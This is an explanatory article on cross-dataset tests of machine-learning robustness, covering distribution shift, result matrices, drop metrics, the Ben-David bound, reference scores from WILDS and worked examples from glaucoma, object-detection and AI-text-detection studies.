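# Testing model robustness by moving between very different datasets: what the results can and cannot show

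## What a cross-dataset test is

A cross-dataset test checks whether a machine-learning model has learned something that applies beyond its training data. Researchers train the model on one dataset, then score it, with no further training, on a second dataset that other people collected separately for nominally the same task. A large drop in score may mean that the model depended on peculiarities of the first dataset. Researchers often call a model robust if its score stays close to its original level. The test is easy to run because public datasets for popular tasks already exist, and it is common in image recognition and medical imaging. The result is harder to interpret, mostly because datasets collected separately tend to differ in many ways at once.

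### Basic terms

Suppose a phone app decides whether a photograph shows a dog. Its makers trained it on pictures from one sunny town, where most of the dogs stand on grass and most of the pictures without a dog show the inside of a house. These pictures come from a *distribution*, written P(X, Y), which gives the probability of each input X (a photograph) occurring together with each label Y ("dog" or "no dog"). New photographs from the same town and the same owners are *in-distribution* (ID) test data. If the app is then sold in a rainy city, where dogs wear raincoats and their owners photograph them after dark, there is a *distribution shift*, and the city's photographs are *out-of-distribution* (OOD). *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025), which uses a similar example with dogs, defines test data as ID when P(X, Y) is the same in training and testing,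 and OOD when it differs.

P(X, Y) is the product of P(X) and P(Y|X), so it can change through either one. Raincoats and darkness change P(X), the mix of inputs, but not which pictures are labelled as dogs. This is an *input shift*, also known as covariate shift. If the city's labellers count soft toys as dogs and the town's labellers did not, the same picture of a soft toy tends to get a different label. P(Y|X) has then changed, which is a *label-relation shift*, or concept shift. The term "OOD" covers both cases and any mixture of them. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about systems that learn from rewards, where knowing that an evaluation is OOD does not show which mechanism changed.

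The app may also have learned to look for grass. If so, grass is a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in a dataset without being part of the task. *Improve Model Generalization and Robustness to Dataset Bias* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes earlier work on chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube in place. The model relied heavily on the tube, which is useless for diagnosis because doctors insert it only after they know about the collapsed lung.

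*Robustness* is how well performance holds up under a stated class of distribution shifts. The class has to be stated because an app can be robust to bad weather and still fail on puppies.

### The protocol

In *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, for example, Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026) trained five standard image networks to recognise glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, in photographs of the back of the eye.

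The experimenter chooses a *source dataset* for training and a *target dataset* for testing. Rahman and colleagues took three public collections of eye images, ACRIMA (705 images), RIM-ONE DL (485) and ORIGA (650), and used each in turn as the source with the other two as targets. The collections differ in colour, framing and the share of diseased eyes, which is 56% in ACRIMA and 26% in ORIGA.

The next step is to match the label sets. This was easy for the glaucoma collections, since they all sort eyes into glaucoma and normal. Zhang and colleagues had to discard all but the five diseases that their three X-ray collections shared. Matching is harder still in object detection. *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) uses four collections with between 8 and 365 categories and scores detectors in two ways.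 One counts only the labels that source and target share and filters out every other prediction. The other converts each predicted label to the most similar label in the target's vocabulary, if the similarity passes a threshold. Without a step like these, a sensible label that isn't in the target's vocabulary is marked wrong, and the drop in score mixes recognition errors with differences in naming.

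The experimenter then splits the source dataset and trains the model on part of it. Rahman and colleagues used 70% of the source images for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. They used the validation images to choose the best version of the network and the cut-off above which an image is classed as glaucoma. They used no target images for training or validation. An experimenter who tunes the model on target images is measuring adaptation instead of robustness.

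The model is then scored with the same metric on the held-out source images, usually called the *self* score, and on the target. Rahman and colleagues used the AUC, which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen diseased eye a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC does not depend on how common the disease is, so it can be compared across datasets with different shares of diseased eyes.

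With several datasets the results form a matrix, with a row for each training set and a column for each test set. These are the averages over the five networks and three repetitions, with the percentage drop worked out from them:

| Trained on ↓ / tested on → | ACRIMA | ORIGA | RIM-ONE DL | Self | Mean of others | Percentage drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACRIMA | 0.998 | 0.702 | 0.660 | 0.998 | 0.681 | 32% |
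| ORIGA | 0.742 | 0.808 | 0.758 | 0.808 | 0.750 | 7% |
| RIM-ONE DL | 0.635 | 0.716 | 0.932 | 0.932 | 0.675 | 28% |

The self scores lie on the diagonal. The last column comes from the usual formula:

percentage drop = (self − mean of others) / self × 100

For ACRIMA the mean of the others is (0.702 + 0.660) / 2 = 0.681, and (0.998 − 0.681) / 0.998 is about 0.32.

The ORIGA row shows that a small drop under this formula can overstate how well a model generalises, because a model that scores poorly on its own dataset has less room to fall. ORIGA-trained networks did have the best average on other datasets, but Rahman and colleagues attribute their 7% drop mostly to the low self score, which is based on only 98 test images.

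Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues (2015), in *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias*, raised the same objection, that losing 75% of a perfect score means something different from losing 75% of a score of 25. They proposed taking the plain difference between scores in percent and passing it through an S-shaped function, 1 / (1 + e^(−(self − mean of others)/100)), where 0.5 means no drop. The two measures can rank datasets differently. For one set of cow recognisers, the percentage drop was larger for the ETH80 dataset than for MSRCORID (92.6% against 82.0%), but the new measure showed a larger drop for MSRCORID (0.61 against 0.57). The new measure's scale is awkward, because the difference cannot exceed 100 points and so the value never rises above about 0.73.

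A percentage drop can also understate the loss when the metric is AUC. Random guessing scores 0.5, so a near-perfect model that falls to chance shows a drop of only about 50%. The ACRIMA networks' 32% drop wiped out nearly two thirds of their advantage over guessing. It seems safest to publish the whole matrix of results and use any single number only as a convenient summary.

### Where the practice came from

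Torralba and Efros (2011) popularized the matrix in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*. They suspected that the image collections of the time had become closed worlds, partly because a simple classifier could guess fairly well which collection a picture came from. They also complained that almost nobody in object recognition trained on one dataset and tested on another, though they later acknowledged on the paper's project page that there had been a few earlier efforts.

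The experiment covered six image collections in active use: SUN09, LabelMe, PASCAL VOC 2007, ImageNet, Caltech-101 and MSRC. It tested two objects found in all six, "car" and "person", on two tasks, classification (does this image contain a car?) and detection (where are the cars?). The learning methods were deliberately ordinary and the same for every dataset. For classification, each training set had 500 positive and 2,000 negative examples, each test set had 50 positives and 1,000 negatives, and results were averaged over 20 runs. The metric was average precision, which is high when the model ranks images with a car above those without one, and has a maximum of 100.

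| Task | Mean self score | Mean score on other datasets | Percentage drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Car" classification | 53.4 | 27.5 | 48% |
| "Car" detection | 72.4 | 44.8 | 38% |
| "Person" classification | 43.7 | 23.4 | 47% |
| "Person" detection | 71.1 | 45.6 | 36% |

(The paper gives 48% for "car" detection, which doesn't match its own scores.) Torralba and Efros said a drop like the one in "car" classification would move the winner of the PASCAL competition to near the bottom.

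The drops varied widely between datasets. In "car" classification, the drop was 73% for Caltech-101 and 7% for PASCAL. The six separate drops average about 40%, but the table gives 48% because it compares the average scores instead. Some drops were negative. The "person" classifier trained on ImageNet scored 20.7 on ImageNet and averaged 33.9 on the other datasets, a "drop" of −63%, because Caltech-101 and MSRC were easy and it scored 76.7 and 61.0 on them. Zhang and colleagues, who use the same formula, treat a negative value as uninformative because they take it as a sign of a weak self score.

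Torralba and Efros used the test to judge *datasets*. They read along a row to see how well a dataset prepares a model for the others, and down a column to see how easy a dataset is. They also calculated that one LabelMe example was worth about a quarter of a PASCAL example for building a car detector that does well on PASCAL. They said the field should have retired Caltech-101 long ago. They considered blaming the algorithms, but set that explanation aside with an example. If every "car" in a dataset is a race car seen from behind, no reasonable algorithm will learn from it that a family sedan seen from the side is also a car.

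Later researchers mostly used the test to judge models rather than datasets. In 2015, Tommasi and colleagues examined whether features from a deep network would cure dataset bias and found that they did not fully do so. Zhang and colleagues used the test to promote a new training method. The calculation barely changed, and the race-car problem remained. A model can get a bad score because its training data never contained what the target dataset tests.

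### Four conclusions

People draw at least four different conclusions from a matrix like this, and each needs its own comparison.

The claim *this model is robust* concerns a single model and usually rests on a good score on one or a few targets. It is the most fragile of the four claims. *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (2025) describes detectors of AI-generated images whose makers said that they generalised to unseen datasets. In other people's cross-dataset tests they did much worse, and one detector's accuracy fell from 100% to 47%. A bad score is also ambiguous, because the model may have failed to generalise or the target data may be hard. On a fourth eye collection, G1020, Rahman and colleagues' networks did no better than guessing, but networks trained on G1020 itself barely did better. Comparing a model's score with that of a model trained with target data,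 as here, helps distinguish the two explanations.

To test whether one model is more robust than another, researchers keep the source and target datasets fixed and vary the model. Among the five glaucoma networks, InceptionV3 had the smallest drop in AUC, 0.179, but it also had the lowest self score, and EfficientNet-B0 scored higher on the targets (0.739 against 0.712). Which of the two is more robust depends on whether "robust" means losing little or ending high, so researchers should state which they mean. These results can't settle the question in either sense, because no difference between networks remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. With three repetitions, only a large difference would have.

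*This training method helps.* To test this claim, researchers train the same networks twice on the same source images, changing one ingredient. Strong random colour changes during training raised the mean AUC on the targets from 0.702 to 0.754. Pooling two source datasets, which many people would expect to help, gave 0.695. This is the best-controlled of the four comparisons because both versions are tested on the same targets, so a hard target handicaps them equally. The gain may still be specific to these datasets. ACRIMA's images are a saturated orange-red and ORIGA's a yellowish brown, so making networks less sensitive to colour addressed an obvious difference between them. The method might give no gain on targets that differed mainly in the age of the patients.

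A cross-dataset test can be used to argue that a dataset is biased. Torralba and Efros did this by keeping the method fixed and varying the dataset. But a drop in performance depends on both datasets and on the learning method, so it doesn't by itself show that one dataset is biased. Rahman and colleagues found that the loss depended heavily on the source dataset and hardly at all on the target, which seems to suggest that the source is responsible. They still did not credit ORIGA alone for its good transfer, because they had cropped its images themselves and because it had fewer diseased eyes and a harder task. Torralba and Efros similarly conceded that a better learning method might have got more out of the same images, since people learn to see in narrow surroundings and cope well elsewhere.

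### What an inference to other data needs

All four conclusions go beyond the numbers in the matrix. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) offers a way to check how far they are justified. It borrows from psychological testing the idea that validity belongs to an interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. In its scheme, M(F) ∧ A → I, measurements M of a set of models F, together with assumptions A, support an inference I. The scores alone support very little, so drawing an inference requires stating A and finding evidence for it.

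They distinguish several inferences, three of which matter here. A *generalization* inference goes from a score on a test set to the expected score on more data from the same distribution. It holds if the test set is large enough and its examples are independent of the model and drawn independently from one distribution. An *extrapolation* inference goes from one benchmark to others. It requires that performance is stable across the relevant datasets and versions of the task, and that a score on one metric is informative about scores on the others. A *conceptualization* inference goes from benchmark performance to performance on the task in the abstract, such as recognising glaucoma. It requires that the learning problem captures the task, the data represent its classes, and the metric reflects success at it.

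A score on held-out source data supports generalization to more source data, and a score on target data supports generalization to more target data. Comparing the two gives evidence about the extrapolation condition, but only from a single pair of datasets. A large drop counts directly against stability between those two datasets, while a small drop supports stability only for alternatives that resemble the ones tested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, states that out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization is possible only if some relation holds between the environments a model was trained on and the one it will be used in. Someone has to specify that relation. Benchmarks such as WILDS, which cover documented shifts across time, place or data source, specify part of it, while an arbitrary pair of datasets leaves it unspecified.

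Freiesleben and Zezulka's procedure has four steps: define the intended inference, specify its conditions, gather evidence for and against them, and narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. They apply it to ImageNet, whose classification contest was long the standard measure of progress in computer vision. Models did roughly 11% to 14% worse on a new test set that other researchers built by following the original method, but their ranking stayed the same, and it also carried over well to several other image datasets. ImageNet scores therefore predict which model will be more accurate on other datasets fairly well, but they predict the accuracy itself poorly. This favours conclusions that compare models over the conclusion that a particular model is robust. However, the stable ranking is by accuracy, and the most accurate model could rank anywhere by size of drop.

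The narrower glaucoma claim is that networks trained on one of these three collections score about 0.21 lower in AUC on the other two, and that strongly changing the colours of the training images recovers about a quarter of the loss. To extend this claim to a new hospital, someone would have to argue that its photographs differ from the training images in much the same ways as the three collections differ from one another.

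## How far apart the datasets are

A failed test counts against a model only if the model could have passed it. When the source and target datasets are very similar, there is usually good reason to think it could have. For example, ImageNetV2, the remade ImageNet test set described earlier, which Recht and colleagues released in 2019, had nearly the same categories and collection method as the original. The 11% to 14% drop in accuracy therefore needed an explanation, and few were possible.

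At the other extreme, researchers train networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on a plain background, and test them on SVHN, a collection of colour photographs of street numbers. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) counts this pair among the shifts that are more drastic than might arise in the wild. A low score on SVHN does not show whether a network learned a shortcut or learned as much about digits as it could from MNIST, which has no colour, no shadows and no neighbouring digits at the edge of the picture.

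*From Approximation to Emergence* lists three reasons why a model with almost no source error can fail on a target: the source has no data where the target inputs lie, the target labels follow a different rule, or the model relies on a shortcut. People who call a model fragile usually mean that it relies on a shortcut. The further apart the datasets are, the harder it is to rule out the other two explanations.

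### Why some failures are unavoidable

Suppose the makers of the dog app from the sunny town now sell it in Bergen and Manchester. The town's photographs contained no soft toys, but 20% of the photographs in each city show one. Labellers in Bergen count soft toys as dogs, labellers in Manchester don't, and the two cities agree about everything else. The training data fit both cities equally well, so both get the same app. Any answer the app gives for a soft toy is right in one city and wrong in the other. Its error rates in the two cities therefore add up to at least 20%, so it must get at least 10% of the photographs wrong in at least one of them.

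The general argument has the same steps. Let A be a set of inputs that never occur in the source but have probability q in the target. Construct two labelling rules, g and g′, that agree outside A and give opposite labels inside it. A learner that sees only source labels receives identical data whichever rule is true, so it returns the same predictor h. On every input in A, h is wrong under exactly one of the rules, so

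error under g + error under g′ ≥ q

and at least one of the two errors is q/2 or more. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) uses the same construction, with q as the share of the data on which two candidate rules disagree.

If the whole target lies inside A, then q is 1, and the learner does no better than a coin toss on one of the two targets. More source data or a better algorithm would not help. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved that the problem remains even if the learner gets any number of unlabelled target inputs. Their construction counts as a pure input shift, because source and target have no inputs in common and so never label the same input differently. Knowing that a shift is an input shift therefore guarantees very little about performance on the target when the datasets barely overlap.

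This argument describes a worst case, since nobody labels street numbers backwards. A child who learned digits from chalk on a blackboard can read a brass number on a door because the child assumes that shape determines the digit and colour doesn't matter. A network may have some of the same preference from its design or from earlier training, so the argument doesn't rule out going from MNIST to SVHN. It shows that success on inputs unlike anything in the source must depend on the learner's prior assumptions. Anyone who blames a model for failing on such inputs should be able to name the assumption it ought to have made. That is easy for digits, but for the soft toys there is no right answer to name.

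### The Ben-David bound

The two-targets argument sets a minimum on how badly a learner must sometimes do. A well-known result in the other direction limits how badly it can do. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved it for tasks with two possible labels. Leaving aside a correction for the size of the samples, every model h in a family of models H satisfies

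target error(h) ≤ source error(h) + ½ d + λ

*Source error* is the ordinary error rate on the source distribution.

The *divergence* d measures how much the two sets of inputs differ in ways that models in H can detect. Any two models in H disagree with each other at some rate on source inputs and at some rate on target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those two rates over all pairs of models in H. It runs from 0 to 2, so the halved term runs from 0 to 1. Estimating it requires no labels.

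The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single model in H achieves. If λ is large, no model in H does well on both datasets, so training on the source can't be expected to produce one.

To prove the bound, let h* be the best joint classifier. h can be wrong on the target only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on the target is at most ½ d higher than on the source, and they can disagree on the source only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these bounds gives the three terms.

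The limit on target error rises as the datasets move apart. Suppose a model has a source error of 2% and λ is 3%. For a close pair with ½ d = 5%, the target error cannot exceed 10%, which is a useful guarantee. With ½ d = 45%, the limit is 50%, the error rate expected from coin tossing. For a distant pair with ½ d = 95%, the limit is 100%, which every model satisfies.

A bound of 100% doesn't predict failure, though. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* gives two examples with nearly the same bound and opposite results. In both, the source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and all have the label 1 except those between 0.97 and 0.99, which have the label 0. (The paper leaves the width of that interval as a variable.) The only models available predict 1 below a cut-off and 0 above it. The best cut-off for the source is 0.97, which gets only the top 1% of inputs wrong. The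 target consists entirely of numbers above 0.99. If the labelling rule stays the same, these all have the label 1 and the model gets every one wrong. If the rule changes so that they all have the label 0, the model gets every one right. The halved divergence is 99% in both cases, λ is 2% in the first and 1% in the second, and the bound is slightly above 100% each time.

A small divergence can also mislead. The same paper places source and target inputs alternately along a line, very close together, and labels every source point 0 and every target point 1. No cut-off model can tell the two sets of inputs apart, so d is close to zero, yet λ is close to 1 and a model that is perfect on the source gets almost all of the target wrong. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues conclude that neither a small d nor a small λ gives any guarantee alone, but the two together do. Since λ depends on the target labels,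 comparing the inputs cannot reveal it. An experimenter who has those labels can train a model on a mixture of both datasets to check whether one model can do both tasks.

### Measuring the distance

The standard way to compare two sets of inputs is to train a model to tell them apart. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) describes this method, called a *classifier two-sample test*. The experimenter takes equal numbers of examples from each dataset, replaces their labels with the name of their dataset, shuffles them and splits them into a training part and a test part. The experimenter then trains a classifier to predict which dataset each example came from and measures its accuracy on the test part. If both datasets came from the same distribution, accuracy should stay near 50%, so the paper treats an accuracy clearly above that as evidence that the distributions differ.

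A formula from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues converts this accuracy into a divergence. If the best classifier in the family identifies an example's dataset with accuracy a, half the divergence is 2a − 1, so an accuracy of 50% gives 0, 75% gives 0.5 and 100% gives 1. The bound uses a more complicated divergence, which in ordinary model families is at least as large. For a task with two labels, the bound therefore stops being useful once a classifier can identify the dataset about 75% of the time.

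Modern networks often do much better than that. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, revived Torralba and Efros's 2011 test, in which a classifier guesses which dataset an image came from. They used six large and varied image collections, training on a million images from each and testing on 10,000 others per collection. When choosing among YFCC, CC and DataComp, a standard network was right for 84.7% of the test images, compared with 33.3% by chance. Across all 20 possible sets of three collections, accuracy ranged from 62.8% to 92.7%, and with all six it was 69.2%.

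A network with enough capacity might just memorise which dataset each image belongs to, so Liu and He ran a control. They drew several fake "datasets" at random from a single real one and trained a network to tell them apart. The network could only do this by memorising, and the task soon became intractable as the number of images grew. With the real datasets, more training images made the network better at identifying the source of new images, so it had evidently learned patterns common to the images in each dataset.

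These results show that the collections differ, but not which differences would hurt a model trained for another task. Suppose one hospital's software prints a small logo in the corner of every X-ray. A dataset classifier could use the logo to identify the hospital with perfect accuracy, whether or not the logo affected a pneumonia model. The logo would do no harm if the pneumonia model ignored it, but if that hospital's patients were mostly very sick, the model could learn to use the logo as a damaging shortcut.

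Liu and He's further experiments give only a rough idea of what the networks used to tell the datasets apart. A tiny network with about 7,000 parameters still reached 72.4% accuracy on the trio above, which suggests that fairly simple regularities are enough to identify the source of most images. Features learned from naming datasets were also of some use for recognising objects, so the networks must have picked up some of the pictures' content too. Neither finding shows whether a cat recogniser trained on YFCC would fail on DataComp.

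There are two more reasons not to use the classifier's accuracy as a measure of how hard a transfer will be. First, the classifier usually receives only the inputs, so it would find no difference between two hospitals with identical X-rays but different definitions of pneumonia. Second, accuracy has a maximum, and ordinary pairs of datasets can reach it. Zhang and colleagues used three collections of chest X-rays, more than 550,000 images in total, and a simple network identified which collection an image came from almost perfectly. A classifier would presumably also separate MNIST from SVHN easily. Both pairs would then score near the maximum, although most people would consider two hospitals' X-rays much closer than handwritten digits and street numbers.

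### The case for distant pairs

The discussion so far favours testing on nearby targets. Chakraborty and colleagues give the main reason for also testing on distant ones. They object that robustness benchmarks typically control the shift and often stay within one family of datasets, whereas a detector in real use has to handle images from a different data-collection pipeline, with other cameras, places, viewpoints and labelling habits. On this view, a test that changes everything at once resembles deployment more closely than one that changes a single factor.

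Their experiment covers two general collections of everyday scenes, COCO and Objects365, and two collections of driving scenes, Cityscapes and BDD100K. They trained a standard detector, Faster R-CNN, on each collection with the same settings and tested it on all four, counting only the object types that the training and test collections share. The score is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds the right objects and draws accurate boxes around them.

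| Trained on ↓ / tested on → | COCO | Objects365 | Cityscapes | BDD100K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.376 | 0.046 | 0.206 | 0.131 |
| Objects365 | 0.286 | 0.198 | 0.268 | 0.103 |
| Cityscapes | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.402 | 0.025 |
| BDD100K | 0.019 | 0.102 | 0.275 | 0.298 |

Read this way, the grid shows the worst losses when a detector moves from driving scenes to general ones, as the abstract states. In the paper's discussion, the grid is read in the opposite direction, which puts the worst losses in the move from general scenes to driving. The table's headings support the abstract's reading. They also give the more believable result for the two driving collections, since BDD100K includes night, rain and snow, and training on it ought to prepare a detector for Cityscapes better than training on Cityscapes prepares one for BDD100K.

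Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that transfer is relatively stable between collections of the same type and much worse across types. Their results support this only in part. Scores within a type vary widely, from 0.025 to 0.286. The four transfers from general to driving scenes average 0.177, slightly more than the 0.158 average within a type. Only transfer from driving to general scenes is consistently poor, with an average of 0.039. The evidence that transfer depends on direction is much stronger. Detectors trained on BDD100K scored 0.275 on Cityscapes, while those trained on Cityscapes scored 0.025 on BDD100K. A distance between two datasets is the same in both directions, so it could not account for both scores.

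Differences in label names don't seem to explain most of the losses. When the researchers converted predicted labels to similar ones, scores in the grid rose by 0.012 to 0.036. The size of this effect is uncertain because another table in the paper gives a gain of 0.15 for the move from Objects365 to Cityscapes, where the grid gives 0.028.

The argument from deployment is sound for some of these pairs. A company that trains a detector on BDD100K's roads and then sells cars in the cities of Cityscapes crosses from one pipeline to another. Its detector's score of 0.275, against 0.402 for one trained on Cityscapes, is relevant to its decision. But it is hard to imagine anyone deploying a Cityscapes detector, trained to recognise eight types of object in street scenes, on the everyday snapshots in COCO. The argument therefore justifies distant pairs only when they resemble a planned use. Some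 benchmarks of controlled shifts also cross pipelines. Koh and colleagues, for example, test tumour detectors on a hospital that supplied no training data, though they require that a shift be possible to solve.

### Floor effects

On COCO, the Cityscapes detector scored 0.015 and the BDD100K detector 0.019. Both scores are close to the *floor*, the score of a model that has learned nothing useful for the target, so the difference between them doesn't show that BDD100K is the better preparation for COCO. The floor is about 0 for this metric and 0.5 for AUC. A detector trained on COCO reached 0.376, so higher scores are possible, but we learn almost nothing from testing these two detectors on it.

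When every model scores near the bottom of the scale, the differences between them are mostly noise. A training method that removes half of a model's shortcuts may not raise its score, because the remaining half is enough to keep it low. A researcher would then discard a method that might have worked well on a dataset closer to the training data.

Ranking models by percentage drop is also meaningless when they fall to the floor. If two classifiers with AUCs of 0.99 and 0.80 both fall to 0.50, their drops are 49% and 38%, so the weaker one appears more robust even though both now perform at chance. It makes sense to check that at least some models score well above the floor before comparing their drops.

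### Increasing the distance in steps

If one target dataset seems too close and another too far, an experimenter can test at several distances. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* with language models they trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers.

Ordinary test sets can be too close to the training data to reveal much about a model's broader ability. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, a model trained on the training problems got 91.7% of the test problems right, while one trained directly on the test problems got 91.9%. Because seeing the test in advance added only 0.2 points, a high score on unseen problems from the same collection is weak evidence of ability beyond it.

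For the graded test, Chen and colleagues pooled 44,785 problems and used a language encoder to turn each into a list of numbers, so that problems with similar content are close together. They sorted the problems into three clusters and took the 2,000 nearest the centre of one cluster as a narrow training set. They then ranked all the other problems by distance from the centre of that training set, divided the ranking into five equal bands and drew 80 test problems from each. The table gives the specialist's accuracy minus the same model's accuracy before the extra training, in percentage points.

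| Model | Nearest band | Band 2 | Band 3 | Band 4 | Farthest band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |

The specialist's advantage over the untrained model shrinks with distance, and in the farthest band the specialist does worse. A researcher who tested only the nearest band would have reported that the training helps, while testing only the farthest would have suggested that it does harm. Comparing the specialist with the untrained model strengthens the design because both are tested on the same problems, even if one band has harder problems than another.

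The reversal rests on very little data. Each band has 80 problems, so one problem is worth 1.25 points, and the loss in the farthest band is two problems for the larger model and three for the smaller. Chen and colleagues interpret the result as proof that narrow training can be harmful, which seems too strong for a difference this small. The evidence that the benefit shrinks with distance is better, because the decline is steady across five bands in both models.

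The distances also depend on the encoder, which places problems close together when their text is similar, even though they may need quite different reasoning. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that another encoder could have produced different bands. Repeating the experiment with several encoders and a few hundred problems in each band would show whether the advantage reverses or only disappears.

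## What makes up the drop in score

Suppose a model loses 22 points between two datasets that are similar enough for a good model to pass the test. The target examples may be harder for any model, or this model may do badly on kinds of input rare in its training data. The people who labelled the two datasets may have followed different rules, or the scoring script may reject correct answers. Each of these problems needs a different remedy, and we can't tell from the drop alone which of them contributed to it.

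### Harder data

Koh and colleagues object to the usual comparison between a model's score on source test data and its score on the target. The two scores come from different test data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the shift. Their example is a model that finds heads of wheat in photographs, trained on European fields and tested on North American ones. Wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, and crowded heads are harder to pick out. If the North American fields were denser, the model would score lower there even if it had been trained on North American fields.

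The remedy is to hold the test data fixed and change the training data instead. A comparable model, trained with target data and scored on the target, gives a *reference score*. The drop then splits into two parts:

source score − target score = (source score − reference score) + (reference score − target score)

Say a model scores 92 on source test data and 70 on the target, while a model trained on the target scores 75 there. Of the 22-point drop, 17 points (92 − 75) reflect how much harder the target is, and only the other 5 (75 − 70) reflect failed transfer. Someone who knew only the 92 and the 70 might look for a shortcut that explains all 22 points, although training on the target's own data recovers just 5.

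The correction can also make a model look worse. The RxRx1 dataset in the WILDS collection contains microscope images of human cells, and the task is to identify which of 1,139 genetic treatments the cells received. Models scored 35.9% on new images from the experiments they had trained on and 29.9% on images from other experiments, a drop of 6 points. When Koh and colleagues replaced part of the training data with images from the target experiments, the score on the target rose to 39.8%, so the shortfall was about 10 points. The 6-point drop understated it because the target was the easier test, mainly due to having slightly more of the most common cell type.

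### Five ways to set the in-distribution score

Getting a good reference score requires more target data than most researchers have. Koh and colleagues describe five ways to obtain an in-distribution score and choose among them for each dataset.

The *test-to-test* comparison is the cleanest. The researcher trains a second model on part of the target dataset and tests both models on the rest, so they face the same test distribution. The target training set must be as large as the source's, since a model with less training data would score lower for that reason alone. None of the ten WILDS datasets has enough target data for this, so Koh and colleagues never use it.

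The *mixed-to-test* setting replaces some source training examples with target examples and tests on the remaining target data. This also holds the test distribution fixed and needs fewer target labels. The score may be too low because the model has to fit both datasets at once. A good score is also a sign that λ, the joint error in the Ben-David bound, is small.

*Train-to-train* is the ordinary self score. It requires no extra work but does not control for difficulty. Koh and colleagues accept it where they have reason to expect equal difficulty, as with wildlife photographs from 323 camera traps, which they assigned at random to training or testing. A typical cross-dataset test has no random assignment, so this justification does not apply.

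The *average* setting applies when the target is a subgroup of the source population. The ID score is the model's average over everyone, and the OOD score is its score on the subgroup where it does worst. A toxic-comment classifier averaged 92.2% accuracy but scored 56.0% on its worst demographic group. The comparison takes little compute and works for groups too small to train on separately, but the worst group's comments may also be harder to classify. Difficulty can't explain the whole gap here, because a training method that gives more weight to groups on which the model does poorly raised the worst group's accuracy to 70.0%.

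In a *random split*, the researcher pools the source and target data, shuffles them and draws new training and test sets. This is simple, but the new test set is a mixture of the two and may be easier or harder than the target. Koh and colleagues use a random split for one dataset of molecules, to match earlier work.

A little target data can reveal a lot about a drop in score, as tests on Camelyon17, a collection of microscope slides of lymph nodes, show. The collection has ten slides from each of five Dutch hospitals, cut into small patches, and a network has to decide whether a patch contains tumour tissue. Networks trained on three of the hospitals reached 93.2% accuracy on other patches from those hospitals but 70.3% on a hospital outside the training data. When Koh and colleagues moved one slide from that hospital into the training set, accuracy on its other nine slides rose from 71.0%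 to 82.9%.

Roughly 12 of the 22 points came from failed transfer. The other 10 are harder to explain. Koh and colleagues think the reference score of 82.9% is probably too low, because one slide gives a model very little data about a hospital. The starting score of 93.2% is also inflated, because it was measured on patches from the same slides as the training patches. Results varied a lot between the ten training runs, with standard deviations of 6.3 and 9.8 points, but the difference of 11.9 points is about three times its standard error. The choice of slide is a bigger worry, because every run used the same randomly chosen one, and another might have helped more or less.

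Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022), in *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, tried to measure the difficulty of each test image without using labels. They trained several networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and gave each test image a *confusion score*, which is high when the networks' averaged prediction is spread over many classes. The networks correctly classified 83% of CIFAR-10's test images and 57% of the images in CINIC-10, a related collection. The mean confusion score was 0.36 on CIFAR-10 and 0.64 on CINIC-10, and most of the lost accuracy came from images with high confusion scores.

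The drop in score does not by itself show that CINIC-10 is harder. An image can confuse these networks because it is a bad photograph or because CIFAR-10 contains nothing like it, and a network trained on CINIC-10 might classify the second kind easily. Confusion scores show which images the losses come from, but a reference score is still needed to tell difficulty from failed transfer.

### Detectors of AI-written text

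In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) trained four standard classifiers to tell human writing from AI writing. The classifiers used 30 measurable features of a text, such as the number of paragraphs and the variety of its vocabulary. The two datasets, PAN and COLING, came from competitions. PAN contains essays, news and fiction, while COLING has shorter texts, covers many more kinds of writing and includes a wider range of language models.

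The metric is F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that are AI-written with the share of AI-written texts that the detector flags. It runs from 0 to 100 here.

| Classifier | PAN → COLING | COLING → COLING | COLING → PAN | PAN → PAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 76.59 | 76.79 | 78.05 | 97.34 |
| XGBoost | 67.23 | 78.53 | 78.56 | 96.94 |
| Random forest | 74.86 | 80.25 | 79.95 | 95.82 |
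| Logistic regression | 76.53 | 75.50 | 82.84 | 95.48 |

XGBoost trained on PAN scores 96.94 on PAN but 67.23 on COLING, a drop of nearly 30 points. An XGBoost model trained on COLING scores only 78.53 there, so about 18 points of the drop come from COLING being harder and about 11 from failed transfer. The support vector machine drops almost 21 points, but it scores only 0.2 points lower on COLING than one trained on COLING. Logistic regression does slightly better on COLING when trained on PAN than when trained on COLING itself.

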